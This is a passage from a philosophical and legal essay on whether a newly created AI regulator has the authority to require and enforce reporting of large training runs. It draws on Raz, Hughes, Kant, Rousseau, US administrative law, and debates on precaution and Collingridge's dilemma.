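The circle depends on premise 4 of the managers' argument, that a right to use force requires authority. Raz rejects this premise, writing that "one can threaten and penalize people without having authority over them." He imagines a law that forbids only plain wrongs such as murder and child neglect. Its purpose is to frighten people whom moral reasons fail to move and to reassure everyone else that unscrupulous people won't exploit them. Salaried contractors who owe the government no obedience could enforce it. They may act against offenders because offenders break moral duties that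 exist without the law.

This helps the agency only up to a point. If a firm hides a run that it knows to be dangerous, it may be breaking a duty it had before the order, and that duty could justify a fine. But if a firm reports a harmless run on the thirty-first day, its conduct is wrong only because the order set a thirty-day deadline, so a fine would require authority. The agency can therefore justifiably use force without authority in the worst cases, but not to enforce most of the detail that makes a new rule useful.

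An agency of an established state can also meet Raz's requirement of being followed by relying on the government's existing de facto authority, even though nobody has yet followed the agency itself. But that general authority may not extend to AI firms. If the five firms could easily move their runs abroad, the agency could be unable to coordinate them even though most people obey the state.

### Barbecues in the countryside

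Raz comes closest to defending coercive reform in an example about barbecues. We all have a reason to preserve the countryside, and in busy areas it would be in better condition if nobody had barbecues there. But everybody does, and the damage is so bad that one more barbecue makes no difference. The government then bans barbecues except in a few places. Raz concludes that he now has a duty to obey because the ban "might reverse the trend," so the duty applies before anyone has changed their behaviour.

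The example does not mention penalties. The following argument is a reconstruction, which combines the example with Raz's two conditions and adds the claim that only coercion will work:

1. Everyone concerned has a general reason to want some practice, such as keeping fires out of the countryside.
2. One person's restraint does little good unless many others also hold back.
3. Advice, requests and good example will not get enough people to hold back, but a rule with penalties probably will.
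4. People would therefore conform better to their reasons by following such a rule, and on this matter conforming is more important than deciding for oneself.
5. So a government that can launch the practice in this way may make the rule and enforce it from the start.

Anyone who uses this argument has to prove that only coercion will work, and Raz himself points to an alternative. Governments increasingly use their economic power where they would once have legislated, for example by giving contracts only to employers who offer equal opportunities. A state that is a large customer for AI could likewise buy only from firms that report their runs. Raz warns, however, that the usual checks on government developed to control legislation and administration, and are poorly suited to supervising how it uses its money. Purchasing conditions are gentler than a fine but may be harder to challenge in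 court.

Raz's word "might" suggests that a reform needs only a modest chance of success, which is plausible for barbecues because giving one up is such a small sacrifice. Suppose it is a loss of 1 to me, and one fewer fire in a recovering meadow is worth 4 in total to the people who use it. Then I have good reason to obey if the chance of recovery is better than one in four. In the certificate scheme, where reporting was more burdensome in proportion to its benefit, the chance of success had to be above 60 per cent. The government therefore needs better grounds for expecting others to follow when the people who go first must give up more.

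### A duty, a fine, and their dates

The argument's fourth step is that Raz's two conditions hold. If they do, people have a duty to follow the rule. The threat of a penalty helps to meet the conditions, because a credible fine lets each firm expect its rivals to report. On Raz's account, coercion can therefore help to create a duty, as well as back up an existing one, by changing what people can expect of one another.

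The duty cannot justify the threat, because there may be no duty until the threat is in place. The agency needs some other justification for the threat, perhaps the harm that silence could do or the legislature's general right to make law. Raz leaves this open. His conditions support the government's right to make the rule but not its right to enforce it, so the argument's last step goes further than his account does. If the government does have the right to enforce the rule, the first fine is easier to defend than the managers suppose, because the silent firm had a duty to report and broke it.

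The duty can also end. According to Regan, Raz concedes that people may ignore a government's attempt to start a coordinating practice if the practice does not catch on. So when reporting is worthwhile only if others report, the duty to report depends on the reform's prospects at each stage.

| Stage | Does a firm have a duty to report? | What could justify a fine? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency issues the order but cannot enforce it | Only if enough rivals are likely to report anyway | The breach, if there is a duty |
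| The agency can enforce the order and rivals are likely to report, but nobody has yet | Yes | The breach, if the agency had a right to make the threat |
| Most firms report | Yes | The breach, and perhaps fairness to the firms that report |
| Firms have ignored the order for years and there is no sign of change | No | Only a wrong that does not depend on the order, such as hiding a known danger |

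On Raz's account, the duty can begin before anyone has complied or the agency has collected a fine, but the order's being lawful is not enough to create it. Wendt disagrees on this last point, holding that officeholders in a justifiable legal system can create duties simply by using their powers.

Raz recognises one other reason to obey, which does not depend on the rule being any good. He opposes his government's policy on nuclear power plants, but he thinks he has a duty not to block the roads to the building sites. If he succeeded, he would encourage others to force the government to change its policies, and so weaken a government that he regards as reasonably just. The five firms would be doing something similar if they announced together that they would defy the order until the legislature repealed it. The argument applies much less to one firm that quietly fails to file a report. It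 also gives the agency no authority, as Raz points out, since even a foreign state could have this kind of reason not to undermine his government.

### What a firm can know on the first day

A new regulator may satisfy Raz's conditions without anyone being able to tell. Raz adds that subjects must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because authority is supposed to help people conform to their reasons, and it can't do that if they have no reliable way of telling whom to follow.

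People can judge an old regulator by its record. On the first day of the reporting order, the five firms have to judge the agency by other things, such as whether its staff understand AI training, whether it has explained its threshold, and whether it has the money and legal powers to pursue a firm that stays silent. If the agency keeps its reasoning or its enforcement plans secret, it lacks authority even if it has chosen the ideal rule, because no firm could have grounds for believing that it had. Publishing its reasoning and plans therefore helps a new regulator acquire authority.

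Whether a new regulator has authority over a hostile industry depends largely on whether subjects must believe that the authority is legitimate or only be in a position to find out. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, finds it hard to tell whether Raz presupposes a "reliable belief condition", on which a body has authority over a person only if that person reliably believes that it meets the other conditions. If Raz does, a firm could avoid the duty to report by refusing to read what the agency publishes, and few new regulators would have authority over a hostile industry. If the evidence only has to be available, a firm that ignores it has the same duty as a firm that reads it. The second reading fits the purpose of the requirement better, because a firm that refuses to look at the evidence can't complain that it had no guidance.

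Placani (2021) doubts that anyone can feasibly satisfy the knowability requirement. If that is right, the problem the managers raise applies to established regulators as well as new ones. A defender of Raz can reply that the evidence need only be good enough for the decision at hand. A firm can reasonably follow an untested agency's order when complying takes a few days of staff time and the danger is serious. It would need much more evidence before abandoning a product on the same agency's order.

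Whether firms can know their duty also matters to the claim that only coercion can launch a reform. If a penalty is what will make the other firms comply, a firm can know that it has a duty only if it can know that the penalty is credible. A government that announces a large fine but hires no inspectors therefore does not give the firms the grounds they need to know their duty, even if all five would, by luck, have reported.

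### Authority over part of a field

Suppose the agency proves good at collecting reports and then starts telling firms how to design their models. A firm faces 100 decisions, half about reporting and half about design. The table shows how many the firm would get right.

| | Reporting (50) | Design (50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using its own judgment | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Following the agency | 45 | 30 | 75 |
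| Following the agency on reporting only | 45 | 40 | 85 |

Raz limits authority to domains. A body has authority over a domain if it meets the conditions there and people cannot know of any part of the domain where it fails them. The firm can know that the agency's advice on design is worse than its own judgment, so the agency has authority over reporting only. Without this limit, the agency would seem to pass the normal justification test for design as well, because the firm does better across all its decisions by following the agency than by ignoring it.

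The limit prevents a regulator from using success in one task to claim authority over another. If a legislature gave a reporting agency the power to refuse permission for training runs, it would have to show that the agency could judge which runs to refuse, and a good record of counting operations would not show that. The agency also can't cite the state's long success in collecting taxes to support its claim to authority, although it can rely on the courts and banks that make tax collection possible.

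The domain limit does little to narrow a new agency's authority at first, because it applies only where people can know that the authority fails, and a new agency has no record of failures yet. The same lack of evidence counts against the agency under the knowability requirement, since firms need grounds for thinking that they would do better by following it. As experience accumulates, the agency should find it easier to prove its authority over some matters and harder to keep it over others, which is a reason for a legislature to give a new regulator narrow powers and review them later.

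### Whether good judgment gives anyone a right

Some critics think Raz's conditions are about the wrong thing. Suppose a university laboratory knows more about dangerous training runs than any of the five firms, and each firm would act more safely by following its advice. The firms would be foolish to ignore the laboratory, but it does not seem to have a right to give them orders. Himma (2007), in *Just cause you're smarter than me*, argues that the normal justification condition neither justifies a person in accepting someone as an authority nor describes when a state is morally legitimate. The second point matters more for a new agency, which does not wait for the firms to accept it.

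Part of the Razian reply is that the laboratory cannot coordinate the firms. If they do not already follow it, none of them can expect the others to act on its advice, so it fails the condition it seemed to meet on matters of coordination. This reply does not cover advice that would help a firm whatever its rivals did. For such advice, Raz has to say either that the laboratory has authority or that it matters more for the firm to decide for itself than to get the answer right. The second answer is hard to accept when the danger is to other people, so Raz seems committed to the first. He can soften it by adding that authority, as he understands it, does not automatically include a right to use force, so the laboratory could have authority over the firms without having the right to fine them.

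Stephen Darwall raises a related objection. He thinks authority is the standing to make demands on people and hold them to account. A founder may have excellent reasons to follow a financial adviser's instructions and still owe the adviser no explanation for ignoring them. This is a serious difficulty for defending the first fine with Raz's theory, because a fine holds a firm to account. Good reasons to report would show that the firm acted badly by staying silent, but the agency must also show that the firm has to answer to it.

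In *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, Raz (2010) treats Darwall's criticism as reaching well beyond authority, to how values give people reasons. In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, McBride (2011) examines Darwall's counterexample and finds that Raz's reply seems to depend on two epistemic principles about what people can know or have grounds to believe. This kind of reply works well against an adviser whose skill the founder cannot check, because the requirement that authority be knowable already rules out that adviser's authority, but it works less well when everyone can see that the adviser is excellent.

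A defender of the agency can also argue, independently of Raz's conditions, that if silence endangers the public, the firm already owes the public an explanation, and the agency demands it on their behalf. Whether the public has given the agency that role, by consent or by a vote, is a separate question. The argument does not apply to the adviser, because nobody else is at risk when the founder invests badly.

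An older objection is that following orders is incompatible with thinking for oneself. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that authority conflicts with moral autonomy, and *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) maintains that Raz's version of authority does too. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, treats Raz's service conception as a response to Wolff. In Raz's account, the independence condition protects autonomy, and how much it protects depends on who is subject to the rule. A company that has to fill in a form loses little moral autonomy, but a reform that told parents how to bring up their children would have to outweigh a much greater loss, even if the experts behind it were right.

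### Whether coordination needs an authority

Raz's account is most useful to a new regulator where people need to coordinate, but critics doubt that authority adds anything in such cases. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* denies that the need to solve coordination problems, even in a broad sense, shows a need for legitimate authority of Raz's kind. A trade body could propose a reporting date, or the largest firm could start reporting first. Once a firm sees that the others will report, it has a reason to report without being ordered to.

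Regan develops this thought in more detail. He distinguishes an intrinsic reason, which is a fact that matters in itself, from an indicative reason, which is evidence of other reasons, as a weather forecast is evidence that I should take an umbrella. In a coordination problem, an order does more than provide evidence, because it draws everyone's attention to one solution and so changes what they do. But Regan thinks even here the order matters only through the facts it brings about. He thinks Raz comes close to admitting this in his concession about practices that do not catch on, since an order that mattered in itself would still matter when nobody followed it.

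Raz has a partial answer, which Regan accepts as an important point. In game theory, people have a coordination problem only if they all know the situation, want to coordinate, and know that the others do too. Recognising that they share such a problem is therefore also a coordination problem. Each of the five firms may suspect that common reporting would help without knowing whether the others agree. A public order lets them all learn at once that there is a problem, which firms it involves and what solution is proposed. A trade body could sometimes do the same, but it would struggle to reach a firm that had never joined or did not yet exist.

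It usually makes no practical difference who is right, because Raz and Regan would both tell a firm to report if the order makes it likely that enough others will. Their advice differs when a firm thinks its own report is unnecessary. One example is the scheme in which the agency publishes safety lessons for everyone and needs only four reports. If the order matters only through its effects, a firm that believes the other four will report can conclude that its own report would add nothing.

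But the other firms can reason in the same way. Suppose each firm has a one-in-five chance of deciding, independently, that it is the one the scheme can spare. The chance that at least four still report is 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.74, so the lessons would fail to appear about a quarter of the time. They would always appear if every firm treated the order as settling the matter. The firms therefore serve their common purpose better by not asking whether they are the exception, which gives pre-emption a use that Regan's critique does not remove. A firm that has watched the other four file their reports, however, knows that its own is not needed, and the agency would have to rely on fairness or its legal powers to make that firm report.

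## Where a new regulator's right to use force comes from

Premise 4 of the managers' argument is that force without authority is mere force. Raz's contractors are a counterexample, because they may act against murderers even though nobody owes them obedience. But the agency does need authority to fine a firm for a late report, and it needs that authority before any firm has complied.

### What an agency inherits

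The simplest reply to the managers is that a new agency acts with the authority of an existing state. People already obey the legislature's laws and pay the fines its courts impose. The legislature gives the agency a share of its power by statute, which lawyers call delegation. The statute usually sets a subject, a purpose, a procedure for making rules and a maximum penalty, and leaves the agency to set details such as thresholds and deadlines.

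A new agency has only the powers that the legislature had and chose to delegate to it. If the legislature has no right to search homes without a warrant, neither does its agency. An agency given only the power to collect reports cannot refuse permission for training runs. The managers can accept all this and still question whether the legislature's authority extends to their firms.

A state can claim to govern more than it controls. In *The Efficacy Condition*, Adams discusses Yap in Micronesia, which was under American trusteeship for some years. Yap had a legislature, a few judges and a complete legal code copied from the United States, but few people knew what the code said, and people settled most disputes by custom. The legal theorist Brian Tamanaha concludes that a state's law can exist even when most people disregard it. Adams replies that the law may have existed only where it was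 effective, in the running of the government and in much of life in the capital. If Yap's legislature had set up an agency to regulate fishing in remote villages, the agency would have inherited a claim to govern them but little power to do so. A rich country may have equally little power over a firm that trains its models abroad.

The legislature may also have less moral authority than it claims, as Raz argues in *The Authority of States* (1986), and it cannot give an agency authority it does not have.

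### Stretching an old statute

Legislators seldom foresee a new activity, so officials often look for the power to regulate it in a law written for something else. The 2023 US executive order on AI, for example, used the Defense Production Act of 1950. American judges have a test for such cases, the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a provision of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Court required "clear congressional authorization" for a rule of such economic and political importance. An ordinary rule needs less support in the statute. Judges are especially wary when an agency claims a kind of power it has not used before.

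In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Trump's use of a 1977 statute to impose tariffs. The statute lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of goods in an emergency, and no earlier president had used it for tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought that the ordinary methods of reading a statute gave the same result. Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine now looks weaker, partly because nothing in the Chief Justice's opinion suggests that he would have decided differently without it.

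Whatever happens to the doctrine, there is a good moral argument behind it. If an agency's right to fine people comes from the legislature, the agency has no right to fine them under a power the legislature did not give it. But under the doctrine, novelty counts against a rule, and the first rule for a new activity is always novel. Legislators can't name an activity that nobody has thought of, but they can authorise an agency to deal with new dangers of a certain kind, and judges can then ask whether the activity poses that kind of danger.

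The size of the power matters as well. In the earlier example, reporting cost each firm $3 million, which is little for a company that trains large models. A power to forbid large training runs could decide which companies survive. An old, vaguely worded statute might therefore support a reporting duty but not a licensing scheme.

### Consent and the window washer

The agency inherits its authority from the legislature, whose own authority still has to be explained. John Locke based it on consent. He held that people are by nature equally free, so no adult is subject to another's commands without agreeing to it. Since few people expressly agree to obey a state, Locke added that they can consent tacitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority illustrates this with a board meeting at which the chair proposes a date and asks for objections, and members consent by saying nothing.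 Perhaps a firm that starts a run in the country after the agency publishes the reporting order has similarly consented to it.

David Hume replied that most people cannot afford to leave their country, so their staying no more shows consent than does a man's staying on a ship he was carried onto and could leave only by jumping into the sea. This objection is weaker against a company that could move its training runs abroad within months. Lea Brilmayer's objection is more serious for a new regulator. She imagines a window washer swinging into a boardroom and proposing a meeting date. The members' silence is not consent, because he has no standing to put proposals to them. An agency likewise lacks standing to declare that anyone who starts a training run accepts its rules, unless it already has authority from another source.

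The encyclopedia entry suggests that Locke could reply that where no authority exists yet, anyone may propose one, and people may accept it by staying silent if they can object without fear. This reply might work for a founding assembly, but it can't justify a first rule that comes with a fine for those who refuse.

Raz doubts that even express consent would be enough to justify authority. Suppose you tell me that if I agree now, I will have a duty to do whatever you say, and I agree. From then on I am subject to your will whether I like it or not, which is what needed justifying. Raz argues that my consent binds me only if there is a good reason why it should, and the only reason he finds that could bind someone for so long is that the authority will help them act on the reasons that apply to them. That reason would support the authority even without consent. He also points out that states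 require formal consent only from some people, such as naturalised citizens and certain officials, but claim authority over everyone.

Consent is more useful for a limited agreement. If the five firms sign a contract to report their runs and to pay a penalty if they don't, a firm that breaks the contract has little ground to complain when the others collect it. But a sixth firm that never signed is not bound by the contract. If regulation always required the consent of the regulated, the firm most willing to endanger other people could exempt itself by refusing.

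### A vote comes before compliance

Democratic enactment has an advantage over the other sources for an agency without a record, because a legislature votes before anyone has to comply. If a fair vote gives a rule its authority, the reporting order can have authority on its first day.

Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's normal justification condition misses the authority that comes from how directives are made, because it judges only their content. We judge doctors by content too, since patients who get the right treatment don't mind whether the doctor read the research or asked a colleague. But people do object when a government makes good decisions behind closed doors. Hershovitz's reasons for caring about procedure include the respect owed to citizens as equals and the control they gain over their own lives by taking part. He concludes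 that a government can pass Raz's test and still be illegitimate, and that a democratic government may be legitimate even if it fails the test, because "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right."

Hershovitz considers a reply on Raz's behalf. If people have a reason to respect a fair vote, they conform better to their reasons by obeying its result, so democracy would count under Raz's test after all. Hershovitz rejects this reply because any true theory of legitimacy could be fitted into the test in the same way, which would make the test empty. Three years later, Raz nevertheless made much the same argument in *The Problem of Authority*, writing that if people do have a duty to obey whoever the majority elects, then an elected government meets the conditions of the service conception. His theory can therefore accommodate democratic authority, but he did not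 endorse the duty, so someone else has to show that it exists.

Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, adds that expertise, which sets some people apart, is in tension with democracy, which counts everyone equally. He also doubts that majorities reliably choose well, citing the philosopher David Estlund's point that voters with a systematic prejudice can do worse than a coin toss. An AI regulator needs both expertise and a democratic mandate, because its engineers may be the right people to choose a threshold, but their knowledge does not make them the public's representatives. The legislature can supply the mandate by voting on the scheme's purpose and limits, and the agency can invite public comment on the details.

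Hershovitz admits that a complete theory would have to address the losers of a vote and who belongs to the community that is binding itself. The managers can vote like other citizens, although five firms will always be outnumbered, and the owners of a foreign firm cannot vote at all. Raz distrusts the idea that citizens bind themselves. He thinks it is a sad kind of deception to tell people who feel alienated from their country that they made the laws they detest. A defender of the vote can instead say only that the losers had a fair chance to persuade the others, which still gives the losers a reason to accept the result.

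### Kant and Rousseau on founding

A vote requires rules about who may vote and how to count, and somebody had to set the first such rules without the authority of an earlier vote. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argues that force can be rightful at this point. Without a state, he says, each person acts on their own judgment of what is right, and nobody has to respect another's property without some assurance that others will respect theirs. Even well-meaning people are insecure in that condition, so he concludes that anyone may compel the others to leave it and live with them under common laws and courts. If he is right, premise 4 is false, because people may use force to create the missing authority.

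The philosopher Arthur Ripstein bases the argument on an idea of freedom. *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce* (Hughes, 2013) sets out and criticises his version. For Ripstein, people are free when they can use their bodies and belongings without being subject to someone else's choice. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Private enforcement cannot give everyone this freedom equally, since some people are stronger than others. Ripstein concludes that there must be a public power that compels people to respect one another's rights.

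Hughes objects that the argument depends on how freedom requires other people to be limited. If freedom requires only that others have no moral right to interfere, a society of good people could have it without any coercion. If it requires that interference without compensation be impossible, no state can provide it, because some thieves always escape and some judges take bribes. A Kantian can answer that in any society we know, courts and police make people much less dependent on their neighbours' good will, even if the protection is incomplete. This seems right, but it makes the case for coercion depend on how people behave, and Ripstein wanted an argument that would hold even for people who never wrong one another.

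Kant's argument is about leaving a condition without law, but the five firms are already subject to law. A defender of the agency could extend the argument by saying that each firm decides alone how much danger to impose on everyone else as long as nobody has to report. The public then depends on the firms' good will, much as Kant feared. This extension is persuasive only if the danger is serious, because almost anything a person does leaves others slightly dependent on that person's good will.

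In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau describes another difficulty, a circular one that faces anyone who founds a state. A new people would need public spirit to accept good laws, but only life under good laws produces that spirit. The founder cannot use force, because he holds no office, and cannot persuade people by argument, because they don't yet understand how the laws would benefit them. Rousseau observes that founders have therefore claimed to speak for the gods.

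The reporting agency faces a milder version of this circle. Engineers who have worked for years under a reporting rule may come to think that secrecy is irresponsible, but the agency needs some of that attitude at the start for the first reports to be honest and complete. A fine can get a form filled in, but it does less to make an engineer volunteer a worrying result that the form doesn't ask about. Unlike Rousseau's founder, the agency can begin with judges and inspectors who already respect the law, while attitudes within the firms change.

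The firms' later gratitude, like their later compliance, would be weak evidence that the first fine was right, because the rule may have shaped their outlook. Approval is better evidence when it comes from people who can compare the scheme with alternatives, such as engineers who have worked in countries without such a scheme.

### A right to make law without a right to enforce it

Hughes argues that a legislature could have the right to require reports, whatever the source of that right, without having the right to punish firms that do not report. Most people would assume that the first right implies the second.

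Hughes begins with an imaginary society of very good people. They have a legislature that makes rules about property and a court that settles disputes, and they follow both because they see the value of having one system. The rules are morally binding, partly because the legislature made them, so Hughes counts them as law. Nobody enforces them, and he argues that nobody would have the right to, because every system of enforcement sometimes punishes innocent people, even when its officials are careful and honest. A state may coerce people only if doing so solves a problem that matters more than the harm it does, and this society has no such problem.

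In real societies there often is, but Hughes thinks states have to show it law by law. His closest example to the five firms is a tax on businesses in a fiercely competitive market. If a few businesses refuse to pay, the rest may risk ruin by paying, and it would be unreasonable to demand that they do. Hughes suggests that even here the government could do without penalties by collecting the tax in instalments and publishing who has paid. The agency could likewise publish a monthly list of firms that have reported. The list would reassure a firm about rivals whose runs are widely known, but not about secret runs, because a firm missing from the list could be hiding a run or have none to report.

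The harm to innocent firms can be larger than it first appears. Suppose companies carry out 200 large computing jobs a year, and ten of these are training runs that they illegally fail to report. Using data on chips and electricity, the agency detects eight of the ten, but it also mistakes one in fifty of the 190 lawful jobs for an unreported run. It accuses about twelve firms a year, and about four of them are innocent. If the rule succeeds and only two runs a year still go unreported, the same method produces five or six accusations a year, and about seven in ten are false.

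An agency may therefore have a stronger case for using a crude method of detection in the scheme's first year than in its tenth. This fits Hughes's view that a state's right to coerce can grow and shrink as conditions change. The agency may still need the fine once most firms comply, since they may be complying because of it. Hughes also doesn't think officials can settle the matter by adding up harms. Wrongful fines carry the stigma of an official judgment and may fall more often on some groups than on others. The state also imposes these fines itself, whereas it fails to prevent a hidden run.

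Conversely, someone can have a right to coerce without a right to make law, as in Raz's bonfire case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions theorists who defend only a duty not to interfere, which is weaker than a duty to obey. For example, a foreign government should not obstruct a legitimate state's police, although it has no duty to obey that state's laws. Similarly, a firm might have no duty to file a report but still do wrong by destroying its records when inspectors arrive.

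Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim. But a right to make law does not guarantee a right to enforce it, so to defend its fine, the agency must prove that it has authority and also explain why this rule needs a penalty and why publicity or payment would not be enough.

### A regulator with no parent state

Suppose a group of scientists announces a world AI authority and orders every developer to report to it. No legislature has delegated any authority to the scientists, and no court will enforce their fines.

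Adams argues that a legal system exists only if it is effective. Revolutionaries who proclaim a republic but cannot get anyone to follow them have only attempted to create a legal system. A statute that everybody ignores can still be valid, but only if it belongs to a legal system that is effective. The scientists' authority has no such system behind it, so its order is not law on the first day. The managers' original complaint that nobody follows the rule is therefore a serious objection to such a body.

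Philosophers disagree about what makes a legal system effective. Hart required that people generally obey its rules. Hans Kelsen thought it enough that either people obey or courts apply the penalties, and Adams extends this to cases in which officials could enforce the law but choose not to. On Adams's view, a new legal system could exist before many people had obeyed it, if its courts and police could act against those who disobeyed. The scientists have no courts or police, so they would have to win obedience first.

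Jeremy Waldron objects that this kind of view would treat an occupying army as a legal system even if it controlled people only with its bayonets. Adams answers that enforcement differs from mere force because it responds to the breach of an existing rule and follows a formal procedure for deciding whether the response is appropriate. This gives another reason to reject the slogan in premise 4, because not all force is alike. But Adams doesn't claim that this difference makes force legitimate, and he accepts that life under law may be no better than life under an army.

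A treaty would put an international regulator in a much stronger position. The states that signed would have agreed openly, as states did in the treaty that created the international seabed regulator, and each could pass a law requiring its own firms to report. The regulator could then rely on national courts, and a firm that objected would be objecting to a law passed by its own legislature. States that did not sign would be harder to regulate. Adams notes that international law generally lacks courts that every state must answer to, which makes it more dependent on obedience than national law and therefore more fragile. If the states with the most advanced AI developers stayed out, a treaty could be valid among its members and still fail to control most of the activity it was meant to regulate.

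### Limits on a first rule

Even a regulator with a good claim to authority can lose its right to a particular fine by imposing it in the wrong way. The relevant standards, which lawyers group under the rule of law, include published, clear rules, a ban on retroactive penalties and a right of appeal. Each matters more for a first rule than for an old one, because nobody yet has experience of how the first rule is applied.

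Besides printing the order in an official gazette, the agency should write to the developers it knows of and ask chip suppliers to tell their customers. People learn about old laws from colleagues and competitors, but a small laboratory about to cross the threshold for the first time may never have heard of the agency.

Years of decisions often make a vague old rule clear, but when the five firms first read their order, they have only its words. If the order covers "any run above the threshold", a firm may not know whether to add together two runs that build the same model, or whether to count a run that crashed halfway. The agency could answer such questions in advance on request, and it shouldn't fine a firm for following a reasonable reading that the agency had not yet ruled out.

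A retroactive penalty punishes people for something that was lawful when they did it. On Adams's account of enforcement, such a penalty is closer to mere force, since the firm had no rule to break. The agency may still order firms to describe last year's runs by a future date and fine those that miss it, because the breach would come after the order. It may not fine a firm for having kept quiet last year. A run already under way when the order came out needs its own deadline, counted from the day the agency published it.

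A right of appeal protects firms from mistakes about the facts. In the example where seven in ten accusations were false, an appeal that cleared nine in ten of the innocent firms and none of the guilty would reduce the share of fines that were mistaken to about one in five. The officials who brought the case should not hear the appeal, and those who do hear it should be able to reject the rule as well as the fine. They also need to act quickly. According to The Regulatory Review, the US government had collected more than $200 billion from importers under the tariffs that the Supreme Court later held unlawful, and officials were still working out the refunds months after the ruling. A small firm might not survive such a wait, so a court should be able to suspend a first fine until it has decided whether the agency had the power to impose it.

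## Whether a state may coerce before there is evidence of harm

Premise 5 of the managers' argument is that a regulator cannot know what to require before the activity exists. Suppose the agency wants rules for training runs ten times larger than any firm has attempted. Its engineers have never studied such a run, so they don't know whether the resulting model would be dangerous or which precautions would make it safer. Their rules might burden the firms for nothing, but if they wait until they know, it may be too late for any rule to work.

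### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is apparent, he added, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. In his example, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution that cars would cause.

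Controlling a technology late is difficult partly because people have built their lives around it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, groups with an interest in the technology's survival also form around it and obstruct control.

Asquer and Krachkovskaya (2020), in *Uncertainty, institutions and regulatory responses to emerging technologies*, distinguish uncertainty about how a technology will develop, about its effects on particular organisations, and about which responses will work. Premise 5 is mainly about the third kind. An agency could be confident that very large runs are dangerous without knowing which safeguard would help. It could also know a good safeguard, such as better security for the computers that store a model, without knowing how likely a theft is.

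However, regulators usually have existing rules to start from. When scientists developed the gene-editing technique CRISPR in 2012, the United States and the European Union already had rules for other kinds of genetic modification. Asquer and Krachkovskaya argue that such rules give officials a default response, which they then adjust in steps. This weakens premise 5 for technologies that resemble older ones, although officials who rely on an old rule can focus on the wrong features of a new technique.

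### The case for acting early

Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, turns the dilemma into an argument for early action. He argues that regulators lack basic facts when they first hear of a new risk. When he wrote, American agencies didn't know whether fracking contaminated groundwater or whether e-cigarettes helped smokers quit. He also argues that a wide range of rules is politically possible only for a short time, because firms that may begin as start-ups with no lobbyists or trade association later have money, allies and employees who vote.

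Wansley argues that American law makes the problem worse because an agency must answer public comments on a proposed rule, weigh its costs and benefits, and defend it in court. Each step requires information the agency does not yet have, so it waits while the industry organises. Wansley concedes that he cannot prove this in the abstract and relies on case studies.

Waiting may not produce evidence of harm, because the firms involved hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to hide bad news or prolong doubt. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for rules, because an injured person must usually show that the harm was foreseeable, and a start-up may be bankrupt before the case ends.

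Wansley proposes letting agencies run randomised experiments with a new technology and temporarily forbid its use outside them. An agency would not need a study showing harm. It would have to show only that a serious risk is plausible, meaning that the theory behind it is consistent with existing science. The claim that fluoride in drinking water is dangerous would fail this test because extensive research contradicts it, even though voters in Portland, Oregon, rejected fluoridation by 60 per cent to 40 in 2013. When the experiments ended, the agency would have to make a rule in the ordinary way or lift the moratorium.

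The moratorium is also meant to keep the industry from becoming powerful enough to block a justified rule. Investors could still back the firms during the moratorium, but they would be betting that the technology will prove safe instead of betting that the firms will outmanoeuvre the regulator.

This argument is strong for products that an agency can test on a few thousand people. Wansley admits that it fits catastrophic risks badly, since randomised experiments with them may be impossible or unethical. An agency cannot randomly expose some cities to a dangerous AI model. It could still test safeguards on a small scale, but such tests might miss whatever makes the largest training runs dangerous.

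### Precaution and its critics

The best-known defence of acting on incomplete evidence is the precautionary principle. Under a 1998 version that Wansley quotes, people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Its defenders point out that some damage is irreversible, and that scientists often cannot predict how a complex natural system will respond to change.

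The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulating also creates risks. A ban on e-cigarettes would protect people who have never smoked, but it might keep smokers on cigarettes. Some defenders reply that most choices are between health and money, and that the principle gives a clear answer in those cases. Wansley thinks this is false of the new technologies he studies. He adds that a society that banned everything potentially risky might have no antibiotics or air travel.

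The precautionary principle is more useful in a weaker form. *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (Gervais, 2010) describes European Union guidelines that require precautionary measures to be proportionate, consistent with measures in similar areas, and provisional while research continues. It also reports a distinction between uncertainty, in which officials have some scientific grounds for suspecting a harm but cannot confirm it, and ignorance, in which they know too little even for a reasonable suspicion. The principle does not apply in cases of ignorance. The agency is ignorant in this sense if it can say only that a training run ten times larger might do something nobody has thought of. If smaller models have shown a dangerous ability that grows with size, the agency is uncertain, and precaution may be reasonable.

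### The case for restraint

Gervais is otherwise sceptical of early rules. He calls a technology inchoate when it is new, its future uses are unpredictable and people have not settled on norms for using it. When Michael Faraday was experimenting with electromagnets, nobody knew what they would be used for, so regulating them might have prevented a series of inventions that regulators could not imagine. Passenger aircraft in the 1920s were risky, but everyone could foresee how they would be used and that they might crash, so regulators had a clear target.

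Gervais considers the argument that a young technology is easier to shape. He accepts that late regulation does more economic damage but thinks early regulation is much more likely to miss its target. Users may also evade it, as music fans did when they responded to legal action against file sharing by using tools that hid their identity. He prefers that courts and agencies make small, case-by-case decisions, because a mistake then affects fewer people and is easier to correct.

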